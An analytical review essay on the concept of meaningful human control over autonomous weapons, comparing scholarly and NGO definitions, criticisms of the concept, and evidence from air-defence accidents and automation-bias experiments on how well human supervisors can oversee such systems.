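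Horowitz and Scharre declined to choose between the modest and maximalist readings, but their definition suits the modest one better. They wrote that the standard should fundamentally help to ensure that people use weapons in compliance with international law, and they define sufficient information in terms of lawfulness. They asked the maximalists what problem would remain if a weapon met every existing rule, and found three candidates in the literature: that nobody would be accountable for its errors, that people would no longer bear moral responsibility for killing, and that the weapon might be uncontrollable. The last should also concern those who hold the modest reading, because a weapon that is lawful when it works properly may still attack a long series of wrong targets when it fails. Even a weapon with a good record therefore requires testing and training.

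### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers were debating control long before autonomous weapons, because people are usually responsible only for what they control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot step outside to help a stranger recognises the reason to help but cannot act on it. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and set two conditions for the whole system of people and machines.

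*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The term is unrelated to the *track* step of the kill chain. The test is what the system would do if the facts were different. If children were at the target, for example, a system that tracked its commander's reasons would detect them and not attack. A weapon can have a good record and still fail this test if it relies on features that only happen to accompany its intended targets. In one experiment, a program seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very well, but it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

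*Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody satisfies the tracing condition if the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that responsibility for its use lies with the commander, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do.

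Unlike Asaro, they do not require a human decision close in time to each attack. Control in their sense can work at a distance, through a machine and long after the decision. But they reject the view that a commander has control as long as she follows NATO's existing targeting procedure. She would have to judge, among other things, how the weapon will perform in that place, whether her staff could deactivate it at once and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. They doubt that commanders could do this without much better training. They agree with Asaro that the robots of 2018 could not track the reasons that IHL requires in unstructured surroundings, but leave open that later ones might.

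Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account has some odd results. The arrangement with the light bulb may count as meaningful control if the bulb lights up only in conditions that a well-informed commander has laid down. The weapon may then track her reasons and its actions may trace back to her, even though a wire could replace the soldier. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a war crime also has meaningful control, because the weapon's behavior matches her intentions and reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, since her control makes her guilty.

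*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an argument that would change that verdict. On this argument, a system must track the reasons that really justify an action, not just those that move its user. This brings tracking closer to what people want from a controlled weapon. But it would be strange if a war criminal could plead that her weapon had been out of control because her own motives were bad, so tracing would have to establish her responsibility by itself. The paper adds that an AI agent may track a person's immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track more distant ones. For example, an agent might correctly find every enemy truck on a road, as instructed, but recommend strikes that would block the road, which the commander needs next week.

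Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that relevant reasons, once weighed, do not always favour a single action, which makes both tracking and tracing harder to achieve. Proportionality is probably one such case. Two conscientious commanders could consider the same radar beside the same apartment block, and one could attack while the other refrained, without either making a mistake. A machine that made either choice would be responding to the reasons, so tracking cannot determine which machine to build. This supports Asaro's claim that a proportionality judgement partly creates the standard it applies, and it gives some reason to want a person to make that judgement.

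### Control that varies with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, abandoned the search for one formula that fits every weapon. They start from three jobs that a human must always be able to do: act as a fail-safe when a weapon is about to hit civilians or cause excessive harm, make it possible to hold someone criminally responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property. The fail-safe matters even if machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall, because machines make different ones. In tests, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches, an error a person would notice immediately.

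How much control these jobs require depends on the weapon and its use. An earlier report for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, sets out five levels, which they adapted from Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it before the attack.
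4. A program selects and attacks, while a human supervises and can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks according to goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. A state may use less human control only where states have agreed on an exception, set out as a rule about what the weapon attacks, where, and how it works. Level 4 is enough for a system that only defends against objects such as missiles and operates in a sufficiently structured setting. Level 3 may be enough when people chose the target during planning and an operator confirms that nothing relevant has changed, or when the attack takes place in a desert or on the high seas with no civilians present. Loitering, machine learning and swarming count in favour of stricter control. Level 5 is unacceptable unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the choice of target can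 reliably be traced to a person.

In one mode, the Brimstone, a British missile, searches for targets inside a box that its user has drawn on the map. It cannot loiter, so the user must already believe there are targets in the box, but Amoroso and Tamburrini still find a "missing link" between the user's decision and the vehicle the missile hits. They see no such link missing when someone fires a salvo at an identified line of tanks and the munitions divide the tanks among themselves. The Royal Air Force had practical reasons to want a closer link. A version of the Brimstone that could operate only autonomously did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the service had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

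The strict default has the advantage of applying the demanding rule to unforeseen weapons until states decide otherwise. But if states had to agree unanimously on exceptions, a single government could block a sensible one.

### Two weapons, six definitions

The table applies the definitions to two cases. In the first, a ship's gun in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles while a trained crew watches and can switch it off. In the second, a Harpy without a data link searches for radars for two hours over farmland with a few villages. Not all of the definitions address these weapons explicitly, so several entries are inferred from the definitions' wording.

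| Definition | Ship's missile defence | Harpy over farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Passes if switching it on counts as starting the attack | Probably fails on information |
| ICRAC | Fails on time to deliberate, but "may be acceptable" | Fails on awareness and on the means to abort |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes | Passes only if the officer can know enough beforehand |
| Asaro in 2012 | Fails, but a treaty might exempt it | Fails |
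| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes if the crew understands its limits | Fails if a radar may move close to civilians |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Passes at level 4 | Fails, since nobody approves the target |

Nearly everyone would allow the ship's gun, but for different reasons. Horowitz and Scharre require only that people set its rules, decide to activate it and can turn it off. Amoroso and Tamburrini also consider it important that the gun only defends, and only against objects. ICRAC had to make an exception to its own conditions, because nobody can deliberate about a missile that arrives in 20 seconds. It allowed such defences because they repeat a small set of fixed actions in predictable surroundings, with little risk to civilians and constant human monitoring. ICRAC was in effect already varying the standard by weapon in 2014, and Amoroso and Tamburrini, both ICRAC members,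 later developed the exception into a system.

Article 36's action clause is the difficult one to apply to the gun. A crew that switches it on because missiles are approaching has plainly started the defence. But if the gun stays in automatic mode for a week's patrol, it is harder to say that the person who switched it on that Monday initiated what it does on Friday.

The definitions also mostly agree about a Harpy searching over farmland. If a radar moves next to a school after launch, the munition will not respond to the commander's reason for calling off the attack, so it fails the tracking condition. Under Horowitz and Scharre's definition, the commander probably lacked the information to ensure that a two-hour search would stay lawful.

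The definitions disagree when the same Harpy flies over an empty desert where a recent survey found only enemy radars. Horowitz and Scharre's definition now permits it, and so does Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's if the commander understands the weapon. Article 36's might permit it if the area is small enough and the search short enough. Asaro's 2012 definition still prohibits it because no one decides on the particular radar, and ICRAC's still does because no one can abort the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini would want a person to approve the radar first, even in a desert.

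The Mini Harpy's maker says that a data link lets an operator watch the attack and break it off. Such a link would satisfy ICRAC's abort condition. It would not satisfy Amoroso and Tamburrini, who accept a veto alone only for defence against objects. Horowitz and Scharre's definition does not require the link, though having it could let an officer lawfully use the munition in places where she otherwise could not.

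## Criticisms of the concept itself

Some critics object to meaningful human control however states define it. They argue that the phrase is too vague to regulate anything, that its supporters look for control in the wrong place, that existing law already covers the problem, or that requiring human control could do more harm than good.

### Agreement on a phrase

In 2024 Austria held a conference in Vienna on regulating autonomous weapons, with participants from over 140 countries. "Meaningful human control" was the preferred term there, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. The phrase already had broad support in 2016, when the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof warned in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* that states did not agree on what it required. She imagined three states that all endorse it. The first thinks a person must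 approve each action of the weapon, the second thinks it is enough that a person can watch and veto, and the third thinks programming the weapon is enough. An observer at the 2014 Geneva meeting reported that an American delegate had implied something like the third position.

Defining "meaningful human control" mostly shifts the argument to other words. Crootof expects that if states adopted Horowitz and Scharre's definition, they would stop arguing about "meaningful" and start arguing about "informed", "sufficient" and "proper training". They would also have to agree on which aspects of an attack a person must control: why something becomes a target, how the attacker uses force, who suffers harm, when, and where. The officer who launches a Harpy controls only some of these aspects.

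Crootof nevertheless defends the vagueness. States often accept a principle first and work out its content later, as they did with the right to life despite differing over abortion and capital punishment. Weapons law already contains two open-ended prohibitions, on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and on those that cause unnecessary suffering. Both rule out extreme cases and leave room for honest disagreement about the rest. She thinks a prohibition on weapons that nobody can meaningfully control could be added, and that states would work out its content by applying it when they review new weapons.

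One of her own examples shows that such a rule may settle little. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already illegal because they were indiscriminate. The United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not inherently unlawful. The general rule did not resolve the dispute, and most states eventually banned the mines in a separate treaty, which the United States did not join. A bare requirement of meaningful control would probably work the same way, excluding a weapon that nobody could aim or confine but leaving the Harpy to later negotiations.

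Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) offers a stronger defence. Lawyers already use control as a threshold for liability and as part of duties to prevent harm, so the idea is not too vague for law in general. But courts can develop those standards publicly, case by case, whereas few governments review new weapons, and those that do rarely publish the results. State practice may therefore clarify the phrase more slowly than Crootof hopes.

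A loose standard could also conflict with rules that protect civilians. Suppose a commander can destroy a target with a guided missile that nobody can recall or with a bomber whose crew can turn back. She expects the missile to kill two civilians and the less accurate bomber to kill ten. If meaningful control requires a way to abort the attack, as it does for ICRAC, she must send the bomber. But Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires her to choose the means that minimize civilian harm, which would be the missile.

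To prevent such conflicts, Crootof proposes treating distinction, proportionality and precautions as a floor. States may interpret meaningful human control to add to these protections, but never to reduce them. She would therefore reject any definition that puts control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians. Her proposal justifies this for civilians, whom the three rules protect, but less so for the attacker's own soldiers, because a requirement that a crew move closer to look at the target could put the crew in more danger without breaching any of the rules. The proposal also leaves open how much control states should require above the floor, so the criticism of vagueness still applies to any treaty that uses the phrase "meaningful human control" without more specific rules.

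### One air strike, many decisions

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal researcher, thinks most people in the debate look for control in the wrong place. She interviewed or talked with more than 50 military practitioners and observed exercises and wargames. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post, she follows an F-16 pilot on a planned strike against a military compound. Her *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) describes the NATO process that comes before such a mission.

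NATO's governing council first approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots, and the commander of the joint force turns the political aims into military tasks. Analysts study how the enemy's forces and facilities depend on one another, which can take many months, and propose particular targets. Other staff check that the intelligence is correct, then ask whether attacking each target would be lawful, whether it would serve the commander's aims, and what the risks to civilians are. A board that includes legal and political advisers discusses each target, and the commander approves it, rejects it or suspends the decision.

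Planners next choose a weapon, in this case GPS-guided bombs, and estimate the harm to civilians and their property. The commander gives final approval and assigns the target to the air component, which plans the flight. Ekelhof reports one estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of all this work.

The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, the damage estimate and a weather forecast of thick cloud and heavy rain. She will probably never see the target. She enters the coordinates and flies within range. Because the expected risk to civilians is low, she may not have to ask for permission again. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, she presses the switch, and the bombs steer themselves by satellite. She has gathered no intelligence and made no legal assessment. Afterwards, staff may need other sources to find out what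 the bombs hit.

Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. A pilot's part in a strike, viewed alone, resembles that of a soldier who presses a button when a light bulb comes on. Ekelhof concludes that the useful question is whether the military organisation controls its critical targeting decisions, and she calls this arrangement *distributed control*.

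Others have reached similar conclusions. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, examined recent battlefield experience and found that focusing on the trigger pull would not adequately protect civilians. It also recommended safeguards in targeting, policy and testing. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a strike by an autonomous weapon that kills six noncombatants, after which everyone asks about the operator. The article suggests also asking about the designers and the planner who authorised the weapon to strike in remote areas.

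But if enough people share control, it is possible that none of them decides what to strike. That did not happen with the F-16, because the commander approved this particular compound after hearing from advisers, and the compound could not move. Suppose a Harpy goes through the same stages. The council approves air defences as a set of targets, analysts study the enemy's radars, lawyers confirm that such radars are lawful targets, and the commander approves a search of the area. Everyone has done their job, but no one has approved the specific radar that the munition hits. In a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), edited by Schraagen, the philosopher Linda Eggert makes the general point that human decisions before a weapon is active do not show that people need no control afterwards.

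Even the F-16 strike can go wrong in this way. Suppose three families move into the compound after the commander approves the strike. Staff are supposed to keep the intelligence up to date, but if they miss the families, the pilot above the clouds will not see them either. Each person may reasonably have believed that somebody else was checking. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests that collective responsibility could help to assign blame for the use of such weapons, though it would still prohibit those with a human out of the loop. But sharing the blame would not ensure that anybody checks whether families have moved in.

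Ekelhof's description of war is convincing, and it is a strong objection to any definition that examines only the operator. It is a weaker objection to Article 36's definition and to Horowitz and Scharre's, which already take account of the people who plan an attack. A distributed arrangement can also be tested by asking, for each change that would make the attack unlawful, who would learn of it in time and whether that person could stop the attack. The F-16 strike passes if somebody is watching the compound and can radio the pilot. A Harpy without a data link fails for any such change after launch.

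This test leaves room for some autonomous weapons. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that a state could lawfully use them in many situations if it followed steps like NATO's and people still decided when and how to use each system. This argument is most plausible where little can change while the weapon searches for a target. Ekelhof thinks autonomous technology could give commanders a better understanding of the battlefield, and so more control, but that careless use of it in targeting could lead to an unacceptable loss of control.

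### Whether existing law is enough

If a weapon attacks only lawful targets and never causes excessive civilian harm, a separate rule on human control would seem to add little. In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, Jensen (2020) regards the argument over how much control people need as a distraction from whether a weapon can select and attack targets lawfully. He infers from the lack of consensus among states that the law does not currently require a human to decide. He wants states to keep developing autonomous weapons because they may improve compliance with the law.

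In 2010, the military lawyer Michael Schmitt had used similar reasoning to argue, as Crootof notes, that the law needs no independent requirement of "humanity", because distinction, proportionality and precautions already balance humanity against military necessity. If that is right, a separate requirement of human control may be equally unnecessary.

Supporters of this view sometimes simplify it to the inaccurate claim that the law judges the effects of an attack. An officer who shells a farmhouse without checking who is inside has broken her duty to verify the target, even if only enemy soldiers are there and the effects are lawful. Another officer may have broken no rule if she checks carefully but kills a family who arrived a minute before the shell. Jensen avoids this mistake because he accepts that Article 57 requires an analysis before the attack and denies only that a human must perform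 it.

The disagreement is then about who must do the analysis. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* points out that the law judges attackers by the standard of a reasonable military commander. It infers that a human must make an assessment somewhere in the decision cycle, but leaves open where. Hua (2020) connects meaningful human control with the duty of constant care, the obligation in Article 57 to take care throughout military operations to spare civilians. If that duty lasts for the whole operation, one good decision before launch may not satisfy it.

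Jensen's inference from the lack of consensus is also weaker than it looks. The lack of consensus is good evidence that states have not created a new customary rule, but it does not settle the meaning of a treaty that many of them have already accepted. Similarly, states disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive, but the rule on proportionality still binds them.

Even if Jensen is right about current law, states might have reasons to add a rule that limits the damage from rare but serious failures. Suppose an army carries out 200 attacks a day with a machine that makes, on average, one mistake in every thousand attacks. If the mistakes are independent, the army can expect one about every five days. If they all come from a software fault that appears on one day in a thousand, the average is the same, but all 200 attacks on that day are mistakes. Existing law might not hold anyone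 responsible if nobody could have foreseen the problem. A rule that required a new human judgement after every ten attacks could limit the damage to ten mistaken attacks, provided the person noticed the problem.

It is doubtful that a control rule would close the responsibility gap. Human Rights Watch expects it to, because there would always be a person to hold liable. Crootof replies that a well-trained and well-informed operator could send out a thoroughly tested weapon that then commits a serious violation without anyone having acted wilfully. She would not be convicted under international criminal law, even though the rule would identify her as the person in control. Crootof prefers a system of "war torts", under which victims could receive compensation and states would have to answer for their faults.

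### When a required human does harm

The most serious criticism is that requiring human control could kill people whom a machine would have spared. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) discusses CODE, an American project to let one person supervise a group of drones. The operator draws the search area, confirms each target and accepts the plan of attack. But if hundreds of drones are exchanging data and changing their behavior as they fly, she may not understand what she is approving, even though she confirms every target. If tests showed that the drones made fewer mistakes without her, safety would not be a reason to keep her in the loop.

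Heller (2023) goes further in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, saying that nearly every critique of these weapons depends on their not being human. He challenges all such critiques, including the claim that machines will never comply with IHL because they lack human understanding and compassion. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) answers that critics do not assume soldiers are mostly good, and that it matters that the weapons are not human even though humans behave badly. Bo (2025) rejects framing the problem as a contest between humans and autonomous weapons, and also rejects comparing their errors.

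Bo has a point, because an army can often require both a person and a machine to approve an attack. The perverse result is most likely where a person is too slow to help, as in missile defence, or where an army forbidden to use the autonomous weapon would use a cruder one. Rules that vary with the weapon, such as Amoroso and Tamburrini's, can allow for such cases if states foresee them.

The rule will still lead to additional deaths in some cases. Heyns (2017) accepts this possibility and argues that the rights to life and dignity forbid full autonomy even where human rights considerations seem to favour it. This position is consistent, but it relies heavily on the argument from dignity, which does not easily explain why death by an autonomous weapon is worse than death by artillery.

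Davidovic also doubts that choosing one target differs morally from describing a class of targets. An operator might attack a man in enemy uniform who is approaching a base with a rocket launcher, or she might give the same description to an automated defence system, which then attacks anyone who fits it. Davidovic sees no moral difference if the information is equally good. But that condition is hard to meet, because an operator watching one man may notice something the description left out, such as that he has put down the launcher and is holding up a white cloth. For Davidovic this would be an empirical reason to keep the operator, and it will be stronger for some targets than others.

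Requiring a person to approve attacks could also make approval in name only look like real control, and Davidovic explains how careful testing might lead to such approval. Developers test a targeting system together with its operators. If the operators distrust correct recommendations, for instance because something on the screen looks like a school bus but isn't, the developers change the display until the operators agree, which makes the operators less of an independent check.

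Suppose the machine recommends 1,000 targets and is wrong about 10 of them. At first the operators catch 8 of the 10 mistakes but also reject 150 of the 990 lawful targets, so the team makes 152 errors. After a new display and more training, they reject only 20 lawful targets but catch only 2 of the mistakes. Wrongful attacks rise from 2 to 8, but the system appears much improved because total errors fall to 28. Developers could avoid this by counting a wrongful attack as far worse than a missed target, and by hiding false targets in the tests. A treaty that required only an operator's approval would not make them do either.

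Defenders of the concept usually reply that the word "meaningful" excludes empty approval. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the legal and ethical reasons for wanting control to distinguish real control from perfunctory control, so an operator who cannot prevent a wrongful attack does not have meaningful control. This works as a definition, but a government can still call its own operators' approval meaningful. The criticism therefore still applies to any rule that does not specify what an inspector could check, such as the time spent on each target or how often operators refuse to approve an attack.

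Eggert questions whether even real control would achieve what people expect of it. A person may ensure that a weapon complies with IHL, but the law permits some killings that are morally wrong, including the incidental killing of civilians in an unjust war. Human control also does not guarantee respect for dignity, since people can be extremely cruel. Victims can have a claim to compensation even when no individual is morally responsible, so this part of accountability does not depend on control.

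Eggert thinks the most promising way for control to secure responsibility is to turn a wrongful attack by the machine into a human failure to prevent it. But people can be at fault for failing to intervene only if they were able to, and a weapon that always lets them intervene may no longer be autonomous. Demanding control might then amount to demanding a ban. This result depends on Eggert's definition of meaningful human control as direct, real-time control over life-and-death decisions. It does not follow from Horowitz and Scharre's definition, which allows an officer to have control because of what the officer knew and decided before launch. Eggert's argument is therefore a problem mainly for diplomats who want the stricter kind of control but also want to keep their autonomous weapons.

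### Whether "appropriate" works better

The Pentagon's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Geneva drafts of 2025 and 2026 refer to context-appropriate human judgement and control. Neither phrase is more precise than "meaningful human control". Article 36 had preferred "meaningful" partly because "appropriate" depends on the context, which leaves somebody to decide what each context requires. ESIL's *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required by International Law?* reports that the African Group of states told the Geneva meeting that the substance and standards of the control matter, not its name. Limits on where, when and against what a weapon may operate would make either phrase more precise.

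Ekelhof's criticism applies less to the newer wording. Analysts, lawyers and commanders exercise judgement without controlling the weapon, and "context-appropriate" allows that judgement to come at different stages in different operations. But the wording does not ensure that anyone judges the particular target, so a chain of people could satisfy it even if none of them had approved the radar that a Harpy hits.

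The new wording is, if anything, more open to the objection that it is redundant. A level of judgement has to be appropriate for some purpose. If that purpose is compliance with IHL, Jensen can reply that states already have that duty. If it includes dignity or moral responsibility, states would have to write that into a treaty.

The word "appropriate" does make it easier to permit a weapon that protects civilians, because it allows the person's role to shrink when a missile is twenty seconds away. But it also makes it easier to excuse nominal approval. *Meaning-less Human Control* catalogues the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examines four that were involved in failures. It finds that the use of such systems has gradually made a reduced role for operators seem acceptable and "appropriate". A government could then defend an attack approved in a few seconds by pointing out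 that its operators have never had longer.

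## Whether a supervising person can in fact exercise control

Most definitions of human control depend on a person who watches a machine or approves what it recommends. To prevent a wrongful attack, she has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and intervene before the weapon hits. The evidence on how well people do this comes from air defence accidents, experiments, and reports about the wars in Gaza and Iran.

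### How supervision fails

The simplest problem is lack of time. In January 2020, hours after Iran had attacked bases in Iraq that housed American troops, an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people on board. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examine the case in *Meaning-less Human Control*. Iranian commanders had told the crew that cruise missiles were coming. The operator tried to get authorisation to fire but could not get through. The aircraft's height, speed and place in a civilian air corridor all suggested an airliner, but the operator was expecting an attack and had only about ten seconds to interpret the radar data.

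A supervisor can also have plenty of time but no independent information to check the machine against. Suppose a system assesses 10,000 radar contacts and misidentifies 100 of them. An operator with her own source of information, such as a camera or a list of scheduled flights, might catch 90 of the mistakes. An equally conscientious operator who has only the symbol the system puts on her screen might catch 10, because of an odd speed or position, since a mistake otherwise looks much like a correct identification.

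People also get worse at a job that a machine does for them. An operator who identifies aircraft all day knows what normal traffic looks like. Once a computer does the identifying, she becomes slower to spot an odd case and to take over. The engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes this from more than 35 years of experience with American air defence systems, mostly at the US Army's research laboratory. A general who wanted his help in 2004 summed up the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley adds that, contrary to what armies tend to assume, automation often increases the training a crew needs, because its members must understand how the software reaches its conclusions as well as what is in the sky.

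Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). Trusting a machine is not in itself a bias. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and its operator only 80 times, she should usually defer to it, and she goes wrong only when she ignores signs that a case is an exception. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it.

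Better machines can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 attacks, 50 of them by mistake, and its operator, who is used to mistakes, catches 40. A better system makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000, but its operator has stopped looking for them and catches 2. Wrongful attacks fall only from 10 to 8.

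### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, the designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower, in crowded airspace where the software is more likely to misidentify something.

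When the Army introduced the Patriot in the 1980s, it advised against using automatic mode. That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, because intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for people to control each one. After the war, the Army had great confidence in automatic mode, and it then reduced its crews' training and experience.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile systems shot down a British Tornado and, about a week later, an American F-18, killing three airmen in total. These were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign.

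A crew decided to fire on the Tornado. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. Bode and Watts quote the British inquiry, which found that the crew had about one minute to decide and that the Army trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those that Iraq was known to have. The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training, who had no good independent source to check the computer's classification against.

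Nobody decided to fire at the F-18. Hawley describes the engagement roughly as follows:

1. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire.
2. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
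3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who wanted only to prepare for an engagement, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
4. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready.
5. As the interceptor approached the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it switched on its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile, but the seeker found the F-18.

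The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot how that would change the order's effect. Article 36's definition of meaningful human control requires a positive human action to start each attack. This attack formally had one, but the person who took it did not know that it would start an attack.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, on the grounds that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight. In his view, the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and a system like the Patriot with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses the Patriot cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software also contribute to accidents. Hawley partly agrees, complaining that the Pentagon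 fixes a system's requirements at the start and leaves most serious testing until it is too late to change the design.

Hawley has a stake in this explanation, because he warned colleagues in writing in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode and regards the shootdowns as confirming that warning. Two accidents also cannot show how often supervision fails, since nobody has counted the false tracks that crews recognised and ignored. But his explanation does not require a failure rate, because it depends on a sequence of events in which an extra human check triggered the kind of accident it had been added a few days earlier to prevent.

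### Whether minimal control has become normal

Bode and Watts place the Patriot in a longer history of air defence systems, which at least 89 armed forces use. Over several decades, engineers have transferred work from people to software, one upgrade at a time. The operator's remaining role is small but extremely difficult, because she must step in at the rare moment when the software fails. After an accident, officials tend to blame her and leave the role unchanged.

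Armed forces have come to accept a smaller role for the person supervising a weapon. Bode and Watts call this a norm, an unstated understanding that nobody debated or voted for. This norm could undercut a treaty that requires human control without defining it.

Their case studies show how the operator's role can go wrong. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 four minutes after the airliner first appeared on its radar, killing 290 people. The crew had told the captain that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's Aegis system showed it climbing. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number would have found a descending aircraft.

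Kahn and colleagues' reading of the same event as algorithm aversion is doubtful. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output, but the Pentagon's investigation, as Bode and Watts quote it, found that Aegis could not determine types of aircraft, which was left to human judgement. The system did have the altitude right, but someone who looks up the wrong track number has not chosen to distrust the machine. The case is better evidence that a confusing display can mislead a crew under stress.

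The claim about a norm is harder to establish than the operators' difficulties. Bode and Watts chose their four systems because each had been involved in a disaster, so the cases cannot show how supervision usually goes. For two of them, the Iranian launcher in 2020 and the one that destroyed a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014, they could not establish whether the system was in automatic mode. The American response to the Patriot accidents also counts against the claim, because it suggests that the US Air Force did not consider the crews' role appropriate. After the F-18 accident, it forbade Patriot batteries to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

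On the other hand, Hawley reports that American air defences had for about 20 years been required to have "positive human control", a term nobody clearly defined. Officials and developers confidently declared that their systems met the requirement, even if that meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". So there is good evidence that armed forces have long tolerated minimal control, but weaker evidence that they have come to think it right.

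### Experiments with an artificial adviser

Accidents are rare and complicated, so some researchers have studied automation bias with experiments. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries across North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults.

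Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's, from features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten more rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and with some features partly or fully hidden. In most of these rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and respondents could keep or change their own. The other rounds had no advice. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

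People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. A well-tested human analyst persuaded them slightly more often than a well-tested algorithm, but if the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the algorithm. Reliance on the algorithm was moderate among people who knew almost nothing about AI, higher among those who knew a little, and lowest or nearly lowest among those who knew most. The table gives the estimated chance that a respondent changed her answer after advice from the algorithm.

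| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (has heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, use of AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make an operator more prone to automation bias than no introduction.

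The experiment is weaker evidence about bias than its size suggests. Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The respondents also got an average of only 2.65 practice rounds out of five right, when guessing would give 2.5, and a person who can barely tell the aircraft apart has little reason to insist on her first answer. Only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly, so the upper end of the knowledge curve is based on very few people.

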